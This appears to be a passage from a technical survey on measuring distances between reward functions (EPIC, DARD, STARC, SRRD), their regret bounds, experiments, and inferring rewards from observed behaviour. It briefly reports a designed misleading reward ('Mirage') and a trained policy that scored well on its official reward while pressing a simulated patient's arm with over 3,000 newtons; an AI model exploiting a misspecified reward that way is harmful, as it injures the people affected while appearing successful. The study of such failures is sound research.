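Skalse and colleagues conclude that they have provided "essentially a complete answer" to the question of how to measure the distance between reward functions. Their theorems support this in one sense, because any pseudometric that is small exactly when worst-case regret is small must be a STARC distance or within constant factors of one. But those factors can be large, and other definitions of regret lead to other distances.

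#### Large constants

The constants U and L do not depend on the two rewards, but they depend on the environment and on the choice of c, n and m. Suppose the booking program handles ordinary trips and, once in a thousand requests, an urgent trip to hospital, with a right and a wrong option for each. Choosing the wrong option lowers the true reward by 1 on an ordinary trip and by 1,000 on a hospital trip, and the program's choices do not affect which request comes next. The learned reward is correct for hospital trips but is higher for the wrong option on all ordinary ones.

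With VAL, a random policy and half the L2 distance, the STARC distance between the two rewards is only 0.001, because the entries for hospital trips dominate both vectors. But an agent that optimises the learned reward gets 999 in 1,000 requests wrong and loses half the range of true returns. The worst switch loses more than 99.9% of the range. U must therefore be about 1,000 in this environment, so a distance of 0.001 doesn't rule out losing the whole range.

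A large distance can also come with a small loss. If both mistakes carry a penalty of 1 and the learned reward is wrong only about hospital trips, the rewards are orthogonal, at a distance of 0.71. But the worst switch loses only 0.2% of the range, so L can't be more than about 0.003. The L2 distance gives equal weight to the rewards for common and rare situations, while the loss depends on how often each situation occurs.

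Another STARC distance avoids both problems. It normalises each reward so that the returns of its best and worst policies differ by 1, and its value, d, is the range of returns for the difference between the two normalised rewards. When an agent switches policies, the change in the true return is the change in the learned return plus the change in the difference between them. For the switches that soundness covers, the learned return does not fall and the difference falls by at most d. The loss is therefore at most d, so U = 1 in every environment.

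This distance also has L = ½. We start with the switch for which the true loss exceeds the learned loss by d. If the learned return falls, we mix in a switch from the worst to the best policy for the learned reward until the learned return stays level. If the learned return rises, we mix in as much of a switch from the best to the worst policy for the true reward as we can without making the learned return fall overall. In both cases, the mixture loses at least d/2 of true return.

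On this scale, which runs from 0 to 2, Estimate A has a distance of 1.6 and a worst-case regret of 0.96, while Estimate B has a distance of 0.4 and a worst-case regret of 0.36. In the first hospital example, the distance and the worst-case regret are both 0.9995. The drawback is that the evaluator has to compute the best and worst policies for both rewards and for the difference between them. In a large environment, that means training policies, which a distance between rewards was supposed to avoid.

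#### Disagreements within the family

Bilipschitz equivalent STARC distances can still rank the same two estimates in opposite orders. Estimate B and the estimate (10, 4, 0), which undervalues the slower train, are an example. If the policy in VAL picks each option equally often, B is closer to the true reward (0.189 against 0.222). If the policy always takes the direct train, VAL subtracts the reward of the direct train instead of the mean, and B is farther away (0.219 against 0.171). Worst-case regret is 36% of the range for B and 40% for (10, 4, 0), so only the first distance ranks them correctly, even though the theorems apply equally to both.

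A single STARC distance can also order estimates differently from worst-case regret. A constant estimate is closer to the true reward than Estimate A is (0.5 versus 0.756), but its worst-case regret is higher (100% versus 96%) because it permits every switch, including one from the direct train to no booking. Neither case contradicts soundness or completeness, which only require the distance and the regret to stay within constant factors of each other. Skalse and colleagues leave open which STARC distance works best in practice.

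#### Finite environments

The theorems assume finitely many states and actions. An evaluator can still estimate a STARC distance in a continuous environment, but the proofs no longer apply, because norms on infinite-dimensional spaces need not agree up to a constant factor. For example, a robot's learned reward might be correct everywhere except in a tiny region, where it is far too high. The L2 distance shrinks as the region shrinks, but the robot's loss need not shrink at all if it can reach the region and stay there. Using the largest difference instead of L2 would detect this error, but an evaluator who relies on random samples may never draw a point from the region.

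#### The choice of regret

Worst-case regret covers every pair of policies, even those an agent is unlikely to move between. An agent that fully optimises Estimate A, for example, never makes the policy switch that produces its worst-case figure of 96%. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong and that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances. The uniqueness result would then no longer single out STARC, because it applies only to pseudometrics that track regret as they define it.

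Nyanhongo and colleagues later proved a weaker regret bound for SRRD, their distance for incomplete tables of transitions. It covers only the regret from switching between the two rewards' optimal policies. Like EPIC's bound, it expresses the loss relative to the size of the true reward instead of the range of returns. It also assumes that the states where recorded transitions start have the same distribution as the states where they end. An evaluator with only a table of transitions may still prefer SRRD, because VAL needs a value function and several samples of what follows each action, which such a table may not provide.

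Lazzati and Metelli argue that no single measure is correct and that the loss should be derived from the application. When the goal is the reward function itself, for use in a situation not yet known, they suggest a standard metric such as the one based on the L2 norm. When the reward is needed only to make a plan in a known environment, they measure the error by its effect on that plan. By this second standard, Estimate A is perfect for a program that will choose only once among these three options and always take the top one.

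## How the distances perform in experiments

The regret bounds for EPIC and STARC hold for every pair of rewards, but their constants can be so large that a measured distance rules out very little regret. Experiments can test how closely distance and loss correlate for rewards that people learn or write. Most measure loss by training a policy on the learned reward and scoring it with the true reward. This tests whether a distance predicts the loss from optimising the learned reward, which is roughly the best-response distance, but not whether it predicts worst-case regret over the whole policy ordering.

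### The first EPIC experiments

Gleave and colleagues began with hand-written rewards for which they knew the right answer. In one task, a point on a line accelerates left or right to reach the origin. One reward gives 1 near the origin, and another is a shaped version of it. EPIC gave a distance of less than 0.001 between the two. They also tried correlating whole-episode returns, which gave 0.56, and searching for the nearest equivalent reward, which gave 0.58. The search took 31 hours to compare all the rewards for this task, while EPIC took less than two hours, or 17 seconds at lower precision.

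On a small grid, EPIC detected a difference between two rewards that a rollout misses. If the agent always moves where it intends to, the two rewards have the same optimal policy, so optimising either one loses nothing under the other. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy under one of them takes a detour, accepting a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of a cliff with a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

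The main experiment used a simulated maze in which a point has to get around a wall to a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards from synthetic data generated with the true reward. One came from regression on the true reward's values, one from preferences between trajectories, and two from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward together with a policy that imitates an expert. They then trained new policies on each reward, nine times in the original maze and nine times with the wall in a different place. They computed the distances only in the original maze.

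| Reward | EPIC distance, random policy's transitions | EPIC distance, random and expert mixed | True return, original maze | True return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
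| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distances clearly separate the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones, and the separation holds in the new maze. But four rewards in two distant groups are a small sample, and distance predicts little within the good group. In the new maze, the preference reward did better than the regression reward despite being about twice as far from the true reward, and both did better than the true reward. Differences of this size probably come from training the policies. Measurements taken while the rewards were still being learned are better evidence, because distance and regret tracked each other closely.

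The adversarial rewards also show that rollouts can fail to reveal a bad reward. The policies trained alongside these rewards earned −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, about as much as a policy trained on the true reward. Anyone who tested only those policies would have accepted both rewards, but new policies trained from scratch on the same rewards did very badly.

The main warning comes from Mirage, a reward that Gleave and colleagues designed to make the distances misleading. It was closer to the true reward than any learned reward on a random policy's transitions, and its distance was only 0.00005 on an expert's transitions, but policies trained on it failed. The choice of transitions mattered less for the learned rewards, whose distances varied by less than a factor of two and whose order never changed. It would still be risky to dismiss Mirage, because optimising a reward leads an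 agent towards whatever that reward overvalues, even if random behaviour rarely leads there.

### Learned rewards and impossible transitions

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* tested whether impossible transitions distort EPIC's results. It first used a hand-written reward that equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and is random noise on all others. Policies trained on this reward did at least as well as policies trained on the true reward in both test environments. The DARD distance between the two rewards was 0. The EPIC distance was 0.64 in a task where an agent must avoid bouncing balls, and 0.53 in Reacher, where a simulated arm moves its tip to a target.

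The experimenters then learned three rewards. Two came from regression, one trained on real transitions and the other on randomly paired states as well, so that its training data resembled the transitions that EPIC uses. The third came from preferences. The results for Reacher, averaged over five runs, were:

| Reward | DARD, random policy | DARD, expert policy | EPIC, random policy | EPIC, expert policy | True return |
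|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Regression, random pairs | 0.031 | 0.130 | 0.027 | 0.061 | 80.4 |
| Regression, real transitions | 0.050 | 0.184 | 0.182 | 0.175 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.064 | 0.251 | 0.165 | 0.170 | 32.8 |

Under EPIC, the preference reward is slightly closer to the true reward than the ordinary regression reward is, although the policy trained on the preference reward earned less than half as much. The EPIC distance for regression drops from 0.182 to 0.027 when training includes random pairs of states. The problem is therefore the learned reward's values on transitions absent from its training data, as the DARD paper had argued.

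DARD ranks the rewards correctly, but its values are a poor guide to the size of the loss in return. An increase in distance from 0.050 to 0.064 came with a loss of about 50 points of return. Under the expert's transitions, the harmless regression reward had a distance of 0.184, almost three times that of the harmful preference reward under the random policy's transitions. An evaluator therefore can't use the same cut-off for different coverage distributions. The same cut-off doesn't work across tasks either. In the bouncing-balls task, the preference reward had a distance of 0.110, but its policy earned 10.8, more than the 9.6 earned by a policy trained on the unshaped true reward.

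The bouncing-balls task also favoured DARD by design. The experimenters chose input features, such as the squared distance between the two states, that would make the learned rewards fail on impossible jumps. Reacher is the fairer test because it used plain inputs, and EPIC made only a small mistake in the ranking there. Replacing the simulator with a learned model of the dynamics barely changed DARD's distances, except under the expert's transitions in Reacher, where they fell by about a fifth.

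### STARC on random environments

Skalse and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on small artificial problems. They generated random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, and several random rewards for each, which gave 49,152 pairs of rewards. They computed 223 pseudometrics for these pairs, combining different canonicalisation functions, norms and metrics, and measured how well each correlated with regret.

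| Canonicalisation | Norm and metric | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | L2 | 0.778 |
| DARD | L2 | 0.782 |
| VAL (STARC) | L2 | 0.856 |
| VAL (STARC) | L1 | 0.873 |
| EPIC | Largest entry (weighted for the norm only) | 0.052 |

VAL did better than EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of the 42 combinations of norm and metric, and 8 of the 10 best pseudometrics used VAL. The choice of norm and metric can matter even more, since a bad pair almost eliminated EPIC's correlation (last row). STARC's improvement appeared in nearly every combination, so Nyanhongo and colleagues seem too harsh in calling it marginal.

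The source of VAL's advantage is less clear. Skalse and colleagues also tried a version of VAL that removes shaping but not S′-redistribution, and it did about as well as full VAL when the norm weighted each transition by its probability. This weighting removes impossible transitions and reduces the influence of rare ones. Much of VAL's advantage may therefore come from ignoring transitions that hardly ever happen, which an evaluator could also do by weighting.

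This experiment measured a narrower kind of regret than the theorems cover. Skalse and colleagues considered only optimal policies, so they measured the loss when an agent fully optimises one reward but a different reward is the true one. Their introduction describes the result as a correlation with worst-case regret, and Nyanhongo and colleagues repeat this description, but the experiment did not measure the loss from other changes of policy. Support for the main practical claim about STARC, that it captures disagreements throughout the policy ordering, therefore comes from the proofs rather than from this experiment.

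Random rewards also make it easier for a whole-ordering distance to predict the loss from optimising an estimate. Estimate A is at STARC distance 0.756, yet an agent that optimises it loses nothing. Cases like this would lower the correlation, but they are very rare among unrelated random rewards. If two rewards each favour one of four actions at random in every state, they favour the same action in all 32 states with probability 4⁻³², or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. Rewards that agree on the best policy in this experiment will therefore usually be similar in other ways too. A reward that a system learns from an expert's choices can be much more accurate about the best actions than about the rest, and the experiment doesn't show that a correlation of 0.87 would hold for it.

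### A continuous environment

The second STARC experiment used Reacher, which has continuous states and actions, so Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distances from samples. They compared the true reward with four hand-made alternatives, using VAL with a random policy and the L2 norm. They did not halve the L2 distance, so on their scale 0 means the same policy ordering, √2 ≈ 1.41 means unrelated and 2 means opposite.

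| Reward compared with the true one | Expected distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped copy | 0 | 0.90 |
| Adds a second, less important target | Fairly small | 1.26 |
| Random | About 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Negated | 2 | 1.71 |

The order is right, but a reward that is equivalent to the true one appears to be almost halfway to its opposite. Skalse and colleagues suggest that this happens because the estimate adds up absolute values, so all noise increases it. That would explain the figure for the shaped copy but not the one for the negated reward, which is too low. More likely, the estimation errors for different rewards are partly independent, which makes any two rewards look less related than they are and moves both small and large distances towards 1.41. The estimates imply cosines of about 0.60 for the shaped copy and −0.46 for the negated reward, instead of 1 and −1, which fits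 this explanation.

Skalse and colleagues argue that the errors are not a fundamental problem if the aim is only to rank rewards. But an evaluator who has only one learned reward, with an estimated distance of 0.90, could not tell whether it was perfect or seriously wrong. Adding a shaped copy and a negated copy of the true reward to every comparison would help, since their estimates would mark the ends of the usable scale. The experiment used only one STARC distance, so it does not show whether EPIC or DARD would have done better on the same rewards.

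### Missing transitions

Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of their 2025 experiments because it relies on value functions. They object that computing these can take about as much work as learning a policy, which direct comparison was meant to avoid. Evaluating one fixed policy is easier than searching for the best one, but the evaluator has to repeat it for every reward. The Reacher results suggest that errors in the value functions matter at least as much as the amount of computation.

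Their first experiment tested whether SRRD, their distance for incomplete data, gives equivalent rewards a distance of 0. They took a reward on a 20 × 20 grid, made an equivalent copy by shaping it, and sampled transitions for each separately using 1 to 2,000 runs of a random policy. The shaping terms were one to five times as large as the rewards. Over 200 trials, SRRD approached 0 with fewer transitions than DARD or EPIC needed. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, the samples never covered more than about 10% of all conceivable transitions. EPIC then did hardly better than a plain correlation, which does not remove shaping, while SRRD remained far more accurate. A version of the bouncing-balls task gave similar results.

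The second experiment used the distances to identify agents. Nyanhongo and colleagues recorded the behaviour of several agents and assigned or inferred a reward for each batch of recordings. They then used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which picks the most common label among the closest labelled rewards, to predict which agent each reward belonged to. The seven settings included grids, StarCraft II, robot manipulation and hospital records, and each had four kinds of reward.

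SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of these 28 cases and significantly more accurate than DARD in 24. The median gain over EPIC was a little over two percentage points, though in one drone-combat case accuracy rose from 64% to 78%. The gains tended to be larger for hand-specified rewards, some of which Nyanhongo and colleagues had deliberately shaped. This experiment tests whether a distance puts rewards from the same agent close together. That is useful for interpreting behaviour, but it doesn't measure how much an agent would lose by acting on the wrong reward.

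### Uses in 2026

Researchers have also begun to use EPIC as a routine measure of progress. In *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model, a network that places images and text in a shared space. The reward for a camera image is its similarity to a written description of the goal. These rewards are noisy, so the team fine-tuned the network to make its rewards consistent with simple facts about each task, such as that a pole leaning 15 degrees to the left is as bad as one leaning 15 degrees to the right. The fine-tuning used no true rewards.

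| Task | EPIC distance before | EPIC distance after | Reduction | Human comparisons saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.431 | 0.278 | 35% | 5,608 |
| Driving a car up a hill | 0.311 | 0.233 | 25% | 670 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 0.344 | 0.313 | 9% | 13,516 |
| Turning a cube in a robot hand | 0.296 | 0.261 | 12% | 8,755 |

The last column gives the number of pairwise judgements that a preference-based method needed to match the fine-tuned model. A simulated judge with access to the true reward made these judgements. The largest saving came with the smallest reduction in distance. Savings in different tasks are not strictly comparable, but the figures illustrate that a given drop in EPIC distance has no fixed practical value.

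Koussios and colleagues followed the advice to cover a broad range of behaviour. In three of the tasks, half of their 2,000 test observations came from a random policy and half from a trained one, and for the cube they generated 10,000 random orientations. Before fine-tuning, they trained the network on the true reward until it could partly solve each task, so the distances show only that fine-tuning improved a reward that was already roughly right. In separate tests, fine-tuning did not work on networks that could not already interpret the scene.

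They also describe EPIC as capturing only the differences that affect optimal behaviour. The cliff example contradicts this, since EPIC gave a distance of 0.27 to two rewards with the same optimal policy. In their own setting, EPIC does something simpler. If a reward depends only on the current state, so that R(s, a, s′) = r(s), its canonical form is

r(s) + γr(s′) − r(s) − γr̄ = γ(r(s′) − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward. The canonical form is just the reward of the next state, shifted and rescaled, and the Pearson correlation ignores both changes. For such rewards, EPIC measures the ordinary correlation between two sets of reward values. In the pole task, the correlation rose from about 0.63 to 0.85.

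*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* applies EPIC to rewards that language models write as code and revise over several rounds. It presents the results as further evidence that later rounds mostly adjust the weights of existing terms, which would explain why they bring little improvement.

There are good reasons to expect only a weak link between how close a reward is to a benchmark's official reward and how well the resulting policy scores on the benchmark. The official reward is different from the score. For lifting a cube, the score might be the share of attempts in which the robot holds the cube up for two seconds, while the official reward adds up hand-designed terms that guide the robot toward doing so. A language model that never sees the official reward can write other terms that lead to the same success, and its reward will then be far from the official one without lowering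 the score.

Training also weakens the connection between EPIC distance and benchmark score. Each candidate reward gets only a limited training run, and one of the few design choices that clearly helped was keeping the policy from the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward. That policy need not be optimal for the reward, so EPIC's regret bound does not apply to it. The distance also depends on which transitions are used to compute it. If they all come from a policy that already performs well, the distance reflects only the narrow range of situations that policy meets, and Mirage showed how misleading this can be. A near-zero correlation between the distance and the score would therefore be consistent with the theory, but it would show that the distance helps little in choosing among candidates in such a search.

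The benchmark scores are an imperfect standard. The two raters who found the humanoid robots' movements unnatural also rated how fully each policy had completed its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 for simple manipulation tasks, but only at 0.36 for robots that assist patients and 0.26 for humanoid robots. One policy for scratching a patient's itch did well on the official reward even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

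### Reward models for language

The experiments in the papers that introduced EPIC, DARD, STARC and SRRD used grids, games, simulated robots, random environments and medical records, but no reward models for language. Nyanhongo and colleagues leave distances between such models to future work, and suggest that these distances should account for criteria such as bias, safety and reasoning.

In principle, STARC is easy to apply here. If a prompt is a state and a complete response is an action, the episode ends after one step, and VAL simply subtracts from each response's reward the average reward of a fixed policy's responses to the same prompt. This removes any bonus that a reward model gives equally to every response to a prompt. Such a bonus doesn't change which responses are better, and it can't be inferred from comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model.

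Choosing the responses is difficult because nearly all possible strings of words are gibberish, and a distance that weights them equally would be useless. An evaluator would have to sample responses from some policy, and the distance would then have the same weakness as accuracy tests, which is that training moves the policy away from the sampled responses.

### Comparing a reward with a person's rankings

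All these distances need a true reward or a substitute for one, which the experimenters could supply because their tasks were simulated. Muslimani and colleagues propose a measure that needs only a person's judgements. The person ranks a set of trajectories, or of probability distributions over trajectories. The measure, called the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, is the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between that ranking and the ranking of the same set by expected return under the candidate reward. Without ties, it is the share of pairs that both rankings order the same way minus the share they order in opposite ways. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

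In the travel example, Estimates A and B both get a coefficient of 1/3 when a person ranks only the three options, because each orders two pairs correctly and one incorrectly. If the person also ranks a coin toss between the direct train and no booking, the coefficients differ. The coin toss is worth 5 under the true reward, 9 under Estimate A and 4 under Estimate B. Estimate A then orders four of the six pairs correctly and stays at 1/3, while Estimate B orders five correctly and rises to 2/3.

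The coefficient depends on which comparisons the person makes. The estimate (10, 6, 0) ranks all three options and the coin toss correctly, so it scores 1. But it would rank a gamble with a 70% chance of the direct train above the slower train, and the true reward does not. The coefficient also counts a reversed pair as one error whether the mistake would reduce the reward by 0.1 or 10, so it does not bound regret.

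Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who had to choose between reward functions. When the practitioners saw the coefficient as well as the reward functions, they picked rewards that trained good policies 41% more often, and their reported mental workload fell by a factor of 1.5. Nine of the 11 preferred to have the coefficient. These results are encouraging for a measure that needs no true reward, but the group was small, and rewards were again judged by the policies they trained.

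## What observed behaviour reveals about a reward

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient requires a person to rank outcomes. Often the only evidence is what the person does, and the person may still be learning what they like. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study how close an observer can get to the true reward in that situation. This depends on how the person chooses and on which distance is used to measure the error.

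### Watching someone who is still learning

In one model, a *learner* takes an action at each of T steps and sees the reward it earns. A *predictor* sees the actions but not the rewards, and must estimate the true reward before each step.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the observed agent already knows what its options are worth and rarely picks a worse one. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) dropped this assumption for a single repeated choice. It used the name *inverse bandit* for inferring rewards from the actions of a person who is still learning them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the problem to environments with many states and add two models of the learner.

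Over T steps, a *no-regret learner* loses at most f(T) compared with the best fixed action, where f(T) grows more slowly than T. Its average loss per step therefore tends to zero. A *Boltzmann learner* chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × its current estimate of the reward). Its estimates approach the true reward, in the sense that the largest error at each step, summed over T steps, is at most f(T).

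Neither model is a special case of the other. With β = 0.5, a Boltzmann learner given the true travel rewards (10, 8, 0) takes the direct train with probability 0.727, takes the slower train with probability 0.268, and books nothing with probability 0.005. Its expected loss stays at about 0.58 per step, so it is not a no-regret learner.

Besides the best-response distance, Abdel Sadek and colleagues use two other kinds of measure for the predictor's error. *Norm-based measures* take either the L2 distance between the estimated and true rewards or the largest error in any single reward, and sum it over all steps. The *KL distance* compares the Boltzmann policies that the two rewards produce. The table gives the results for a single state with |A| actions.

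| Measure of total error | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| Best-response distance | At most 1 + f(T) | Conjecture: grows more slowly than T |
| KL distance | Can grow in proportion to T | Conjecture: at most of order β√(\|A\|T) |
| Largest reward error | Can grow in proportion to T | Proved to grow more slowly than T, once the learner has tried every action |

### What a no-regret learner reveals

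Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that the travel rewards become 1, 0.8 and 0. The predictor can keep its best-response distance low by assigning, at each step, a reward of 1 to the learner's last action and 0 to all others. Its distance at each step then equals the learner's loss one step earlier. At the first step there is no earlier action to use, but the distance is at most 1, so the total is at most 1 + f(T). If a traveller books nothing once, takes the slower train twice and then always takes the direct train, the traveller's regret is 1.4 and the predictor's total distance is at most 2.4.

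The predictor doesn't need information about how the learner learns. But its estimates contain no information beyond the last action, so a system that optimised them would act exactly like one that imitated the traveller.

For environments with many states, Abdel Sadek and colleagues copy the learner's last action in each state and give a bound of |S| + f(T), where |S| is the number of states. This is correct if actions do not affect which state comes next, because the first guess in each state then loses at most 1. It fails if a mistake has lasting effects. Suppose the first action leads either to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step or to one that never gives any. The predictor must choose its first policy before seeing any action, and a wrong guess loses T − 1, but the bound would be 3 if the learner chose correctly from the start. The result therefore needs a further assumption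 about how much reward one mistake can lose.

Recovering the full reward is impossible in general, even with one state. The proof uses a learner that always takes action 1. With three actions, this learner has no regret whether the true reward is (1, 0, 0) or (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the predictor receives the same actions in both cases. The two rewards are 0.816 apart in L2 distance, so by the triangle inequality any estimate is at least 0.408 from one of them. The predictor may repeat this error at every step, so the total error can grow in proportion to the number of steps, T.

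Observed behaviour can leave the reward ambiguous even though STARC distance does not depend on scale or shaping. The true travel reward and Estimate A both make "always take the direct train" optimal, but the STARC distance between them is 0.756. Any estimate is therefore at least 0.378 from one of them, however long the predictor watches. The best estimate for this pair is (1, 0, 0), which is 0.416 from both. If the true reward could be any reward that puts the direct train first, the error of this estimate could be nearly 0.5, and every other estimate has a larger worst-case error.

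Averaging leads to the same estimate. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) averages over a bounded set of the rewards that fit an expert's behaviour. If such a set is symmetric between the slower train and no booking, its average gives them equal reward and so orders policies as (1, 0, 0) does. This is a sensible way to choose a reward when nothing else is known, but it adds no information about the slower train.

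The learner in the impossibility proof never explores, but even a learner that explores may not reveal its rewards. Rewards in this model are not random, so a learner can try each option once and then keep to the best one. Its regret is at most 2, and it takes the same actions under the true reward and Estimate A. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example with random rewards. The learner in that example picks options at random for about T^(2/3) steps and then commits to the one with the highest average. It is no-regret whatever the true rewards are, but its actions reveal only which option it settled on.

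### Exploration that depends on the rewards

A learner reveals more about its rewards if it gives up on bad options sooner than on mediocre ones. Successive elimination does this. It tries each remaining option once per round and, after r rounds, drops any option whose average reward is more than 2√(2 log T / r) below the highest average. With T = 100,000 and a best reward of 1, it drops "no booking" (reward 0) after about 92 rounds and the slower train (reward 0.8) after about 2,300. An observer who knows the rule can use these round counts to calculate how far each option's reward falls below the best, about 1 and 0.2.

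Guo and colleagues prove that this works for successive elimination and for a family of algorithms that always pick the option with the highest optimistic estimate. If the learner tries an option n times on average, the error in that option's estimated reward is about 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor. They also prove that no method can do much better in general, even when the learner's algorithm is known. An efficient learner tries a bad option only about log T times, so the error for that option shrinks very slowly as T grows. A learner that explores more has higher regret, but its rewards can be estimated more precisely.

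The observer has to know the learner's algorithm. Guo and colleagues show that a generic formula based only on how often the learner took each option can leave an error that never vanishes. If the observer knows the algorithm but not the constant in its elimination rule, all the estimated gaps are wrong by the same factor. STARC ignores scale, so this error does not affect the distance it measures.

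Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, consider learners that choose at random. A well-known example is Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, given what the learner has seen so far. They try to recover the learner's beliefs instead of the true rewards, because only beliefs can influence its actions. In their reference model, the probability of option a is

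q(a) = v((μ(a) − κ) / u(a))

where μ(a) is the believed average reward, u(a) is the learner's uncertainty about it, v is a known increasing function, and κ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The observer can calculate u(a) from the actions so far, given the learner's initial uncertainty and the amount of noise in the rewards. Inverting v gives the believed gap between two options, and κ cancels:

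μ(a) − μ(b) = u(a) v⁻¹(q(a)) − u(b) v⁻¹(q(b))

The observer also needs to estimate the probabilities. This is easy if the learner updates its beliefs only after a batch of, say, 500 choices, since the observer can then count how often it picks each option. The method becomes unstable once the learner settles on one option, because very different beliefs then lead to almost the same behaviour. Petriconi and colleagues therefore count only steps on which the learner takes an option other than its eventual favourite and both options have at least a minimum probability. In a simulation of several learners with four options, they set this minimum at 0.4, so the results cover only times when the learner was almost evenly split between two options. Their headline error falls towards zero over time, but mainly because fewer steps count. The average error on the counted steps levels off.

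### Action frequencies of a Boltzmann learner

A Boltzmann learner with a fixed β never settles on one option, so its mistakes keep revealing how much worse the other options are. If p(a) is the probability of action a, then

R(a) − R(b) = (1/β) log(p(a) / p(b))

With β = 0.5, probabilities of 0.727 and 0.268 imply a reward gap of 2 between the trains, and probabilities of 0.727 and 0.005 imply a gap of about 10 between the direct train and no booking.

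Adding a constant to all rewards does not affect these choices. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore assume that the predictor knows the sum σ of the true rewards. Their *averaging estimator* treats the share of past steps on which the learner took action a, written pₜ(a), as if it were the final Boltzmann probability:

Rₜ(a) = (1/β) × [log pₜ(a) − average of log pₜ over all actions] + σ/|A|

With exact probabilities, this returns (10, 8, 0) for σ = 18 and (4, 2, −6) for σ = 0. The second result is STARC's canonical form of the true reward, so a predictor can achieve a small STARC distance without knowing σ.

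Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the largest error in the estimate at step t is at most

(2 / βκₜ) × √(2 log(2|A|(T − 1)/ε) / (t − 1)) + (1/κₜ) × f(t − 1)/(t − 1)

once the learner has tried every action. The first term covers chance variation in the learner's choices, and the second covers its past errors about its own rewards. κₜ is the smallest probability of any action, either in the observed frequencies or in the true Boltzmann policy. If κₜ stays above a fixed value and f(T) is of order √T, the total error over T steps is of order √T, up to a logarithmic factor.

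The bound is weak when the learner rarely chooses some action, because it divides by κₜ. In the travel example, κₜ is at most 0.0049. For a learner that already knows its rewards, with ε = 0.05 and a million observed steps, the bound allows an error of about 5, half the range of the rewards, while the typical error would be around 0.02. The proof assumes that the frequency of a rare action can be off by as much as that of a common one, but a rare action's frequency varies much less. An inequality that took this into account would divide the first term by roughly √κₜ instead of κₜ, making that term about 14 times smaller here.

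Rare actions still cause errors in small samples. In 1,000 steps, the learner books nothing about five times. If it does so only three times, the estimated reward gap between the direct train and no booking is 11 instead of 10. Two fewer trips on the slower train would change the estimated gap between the trains by only about 0.015. But an error of 1 in the worst option's reward hardly affects the policy ordering, since the STARC distance between the estimated and true rewards is only about 0.009.

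The estimator is undefined until the learner has tried every option, because the logarithm of zero is infinite, and the bound leaves out the error up to that point. The learner first chooses to book nothing after about 200 steps on average when β = 0.5, and after about 25,000 when β = 1. An agent that makes fewer mistakes therefore reveals less about its worst options. An agent that chooses almost at random also reveals little, because its β is small and the estimator multiplies every error in the logarithms by 1/β.

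With many states, the frequencies reveal the differences between action values within each state, but not a constant added to the value of every action in that state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) therefore concludes that an expert's behaviour identifies the reward only up to a potential that depends on the state. If rewards may also depend on the next state, behaviour doesn't reveal S′-redistribution either. Skalse and Abate use the fact that only these two changes leave Boltzmann behaviour the same. Neither changes the policy ordering, so with the right model and unlimited data, an observer can infer a reward at a STARC distance of zero from the true one in the environment where the agent acts.

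Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how quickly the error can fall when the expert is no longer learning. They consider candidate rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and fit the weights using a model similar to the Boltzmann one, in which an agent maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. The squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observed trajectories. Each feature counts towards this error according to how strongly it affects the fit to behaviour, so a feature that hardly affects the fit can have a badly wrong weight even when this error is small. The expert need not follow the model, but if it doesn't, the error is measured from the best-fitting weights, which may not describe what the expert wants.

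### The KL distance and what it implies

The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Abdel Sadek and colleagues apply it to Boltzmann policies and add it up over all steps. Write pₜ for the Boltzmann policy of the estimate and p\* for that of the true reward. The distance is

Σₜ KL(pₜ ‖ p\*) = Σₜ Σₐ pₜ(a) log(pₜ(a) / p\*(a))

The KL divergence is large if an action that is very unlikely under the true reward is likely under the estimate. With β = 0.5, it is 1.05 per step for Estimate A and 0.46 for Estimate B, so B is closer to the true reward by this measure, as it is under STARC. However, the divergence also depends on the reward's scale, which STARC ignores. Multiplying the true reward by 100 leaves the policy ordering unchanged, but the resulting policy almost always takes the direct train, and the KL divergence is 0.32.

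A no-regret learner gives no guarantee for this distance either. The published proof applies an inequality about policies directly to reward vectors, but its conclusion still holds. The reward vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) have different Boltzmann policies, so every estimate is at least some fixed distance from one or both of them.

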